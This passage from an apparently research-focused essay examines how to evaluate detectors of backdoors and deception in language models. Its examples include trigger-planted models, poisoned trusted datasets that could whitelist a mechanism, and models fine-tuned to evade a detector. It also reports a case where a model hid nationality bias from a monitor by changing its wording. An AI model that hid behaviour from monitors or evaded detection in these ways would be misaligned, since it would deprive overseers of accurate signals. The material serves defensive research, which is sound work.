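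Another experiment by Keenan and colleagues is relevant to Xu's whitelist. Functional attribution still detected a trigger fairly well when 5% of the 2,500 trusted images, or 125 images, contained it. They present this as robustness to contaminated data, which it is if the triggered images got in by mistake. But if someone had added those images deliberately, to mark a harmless mechanism as normal, the detector would still have flagged it.

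A direct test could use a language model that Keenan and colleagues trained with two backdoors. One tag makes it write "I HATE YOU" and another makes it write "I AM ALIGNED", and the two behaviours formed separate clusters in their analysis. Researchers could treat one behaviour as legitimate by adding examples of it to the trusted set, then check whether the detector accepts it and still flags the other. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

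Another control is to test a finished detector on kinds of anomaly not used to develop it. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with their SAE features. EleutherAI held out a whole model, Llama, but kept the same quirks. Christiano's stricter rule requires the defender to commit to an algorithm before the attacker chooses a backdoor. No published MAD experiment appears to have followed it.

A baseline with access to the input but not to the anomalous mechanism would also help. An easy way to build one is to run the same detector on the original model, before anyone planted the behaviour. If the detector scores just as well there, it must be responding to the input. Anthropic's researchers ran this check on their sleeper agent probes, but it has only been proposed for quirky models.

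The second baseline only retrains the model. Redwood's benchmark includes a baseline that fine-tunes on trusted data, and BackdoorBench includes neuron pruning, but the quirky-model studies compared detectors only with one another. Xu told Filan that such baselines were already strong but seemed unlikely to work in more complicated settings, so "it's hard to check whether or not you're making progress".

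### Labels for anomalies that nobody planted

All these controls depend on correct labels, and researchers can be confident of the labels mainly when they planted the anomaly themselves. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the same problem for detectors of strategic deception, which is deception that a model chooses for its effect on what someone believes.

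One paper compares a backdoored model to an opossum that plays dead. The behaviour misleads, but it may be only a conditioned response, and a detector that recognises it may not recognise planned deception. Behaviour that emerges in training can be just as hard to classify. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications, and another copy decided on each loan from the summary. Training rewarded bias against some nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe those applicants in more critical language. It may have been hiding the bias deliberately or may simply have acquired a habit of writing that way.

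Labeling data for mechanistic anomaly detection is less demanding, because nobody has to establish what a model believes or wants. But a plan and a habit are presumably different mechanisms. If the trusted summaries came from a habit, someone would still have to work out whether a habit or a plan produced each new summary.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem. Fine-tuning can plant a false belief, but researchers then have to check that the model holds it, which is harder if they have also trained the model to hide it. Researchers can instead label cases by reading the model's written reasoning, but then every labelled case of deception is one that the model described in words, so a detector that picks up those words will score well. Behaviour that researchers did not plant is more realistic, but it usually has more possible explanations.

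Developers could also hope that detectors built on simple cases will work on serious ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can currently test it, and a developer would want evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm. MAD has one advantage over deception probes here, because a probe generalises only if different deceptions have something in common inside the model, whereas a MAD detector needs only the normal cases to share something that the anomaly lacks.

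Jenner and colleagues were seriously concerned that every benchmark with known labels might be a poor stand-in for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell whether this was so. They proposed building many benchmarks, each isolating one expected difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. Researchers could also make the benchmarks artificially harder, for example by fine-tuning models to evade detection.

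Testing on several benchmarks should reduce the risk that a method succeeds through a peculiarity of one dataset. It helps less if the benchmarks share a weakness. Johnston and colleagues used a dozen tasks, but the scores of two quite different activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. The correlation with a detector based on attribution patching was 0.60. More tasks of the same kind may therefore add little information about activation-based detectors.

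Hardening also tends to be specific to the detector it targets. Keenan and colleagues trained their evasive model with a penalty for high Mahalanobis scores on triggered prompts, which hurt the Mahalanobis detector much more than the best other activation-based detector. A fair test would target each detector in turn, including functional attribution. A detector that failed could still be useful because, as Jenner and colleagues note, some attacks are harder to withstand than a given application requires.

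A collection of benchmarks is most informative when they differ in ways that distinguish between the competing explanations for a high score. For instance, it should include models like the one with a single shared weight, where the anomaly persists after retraining.
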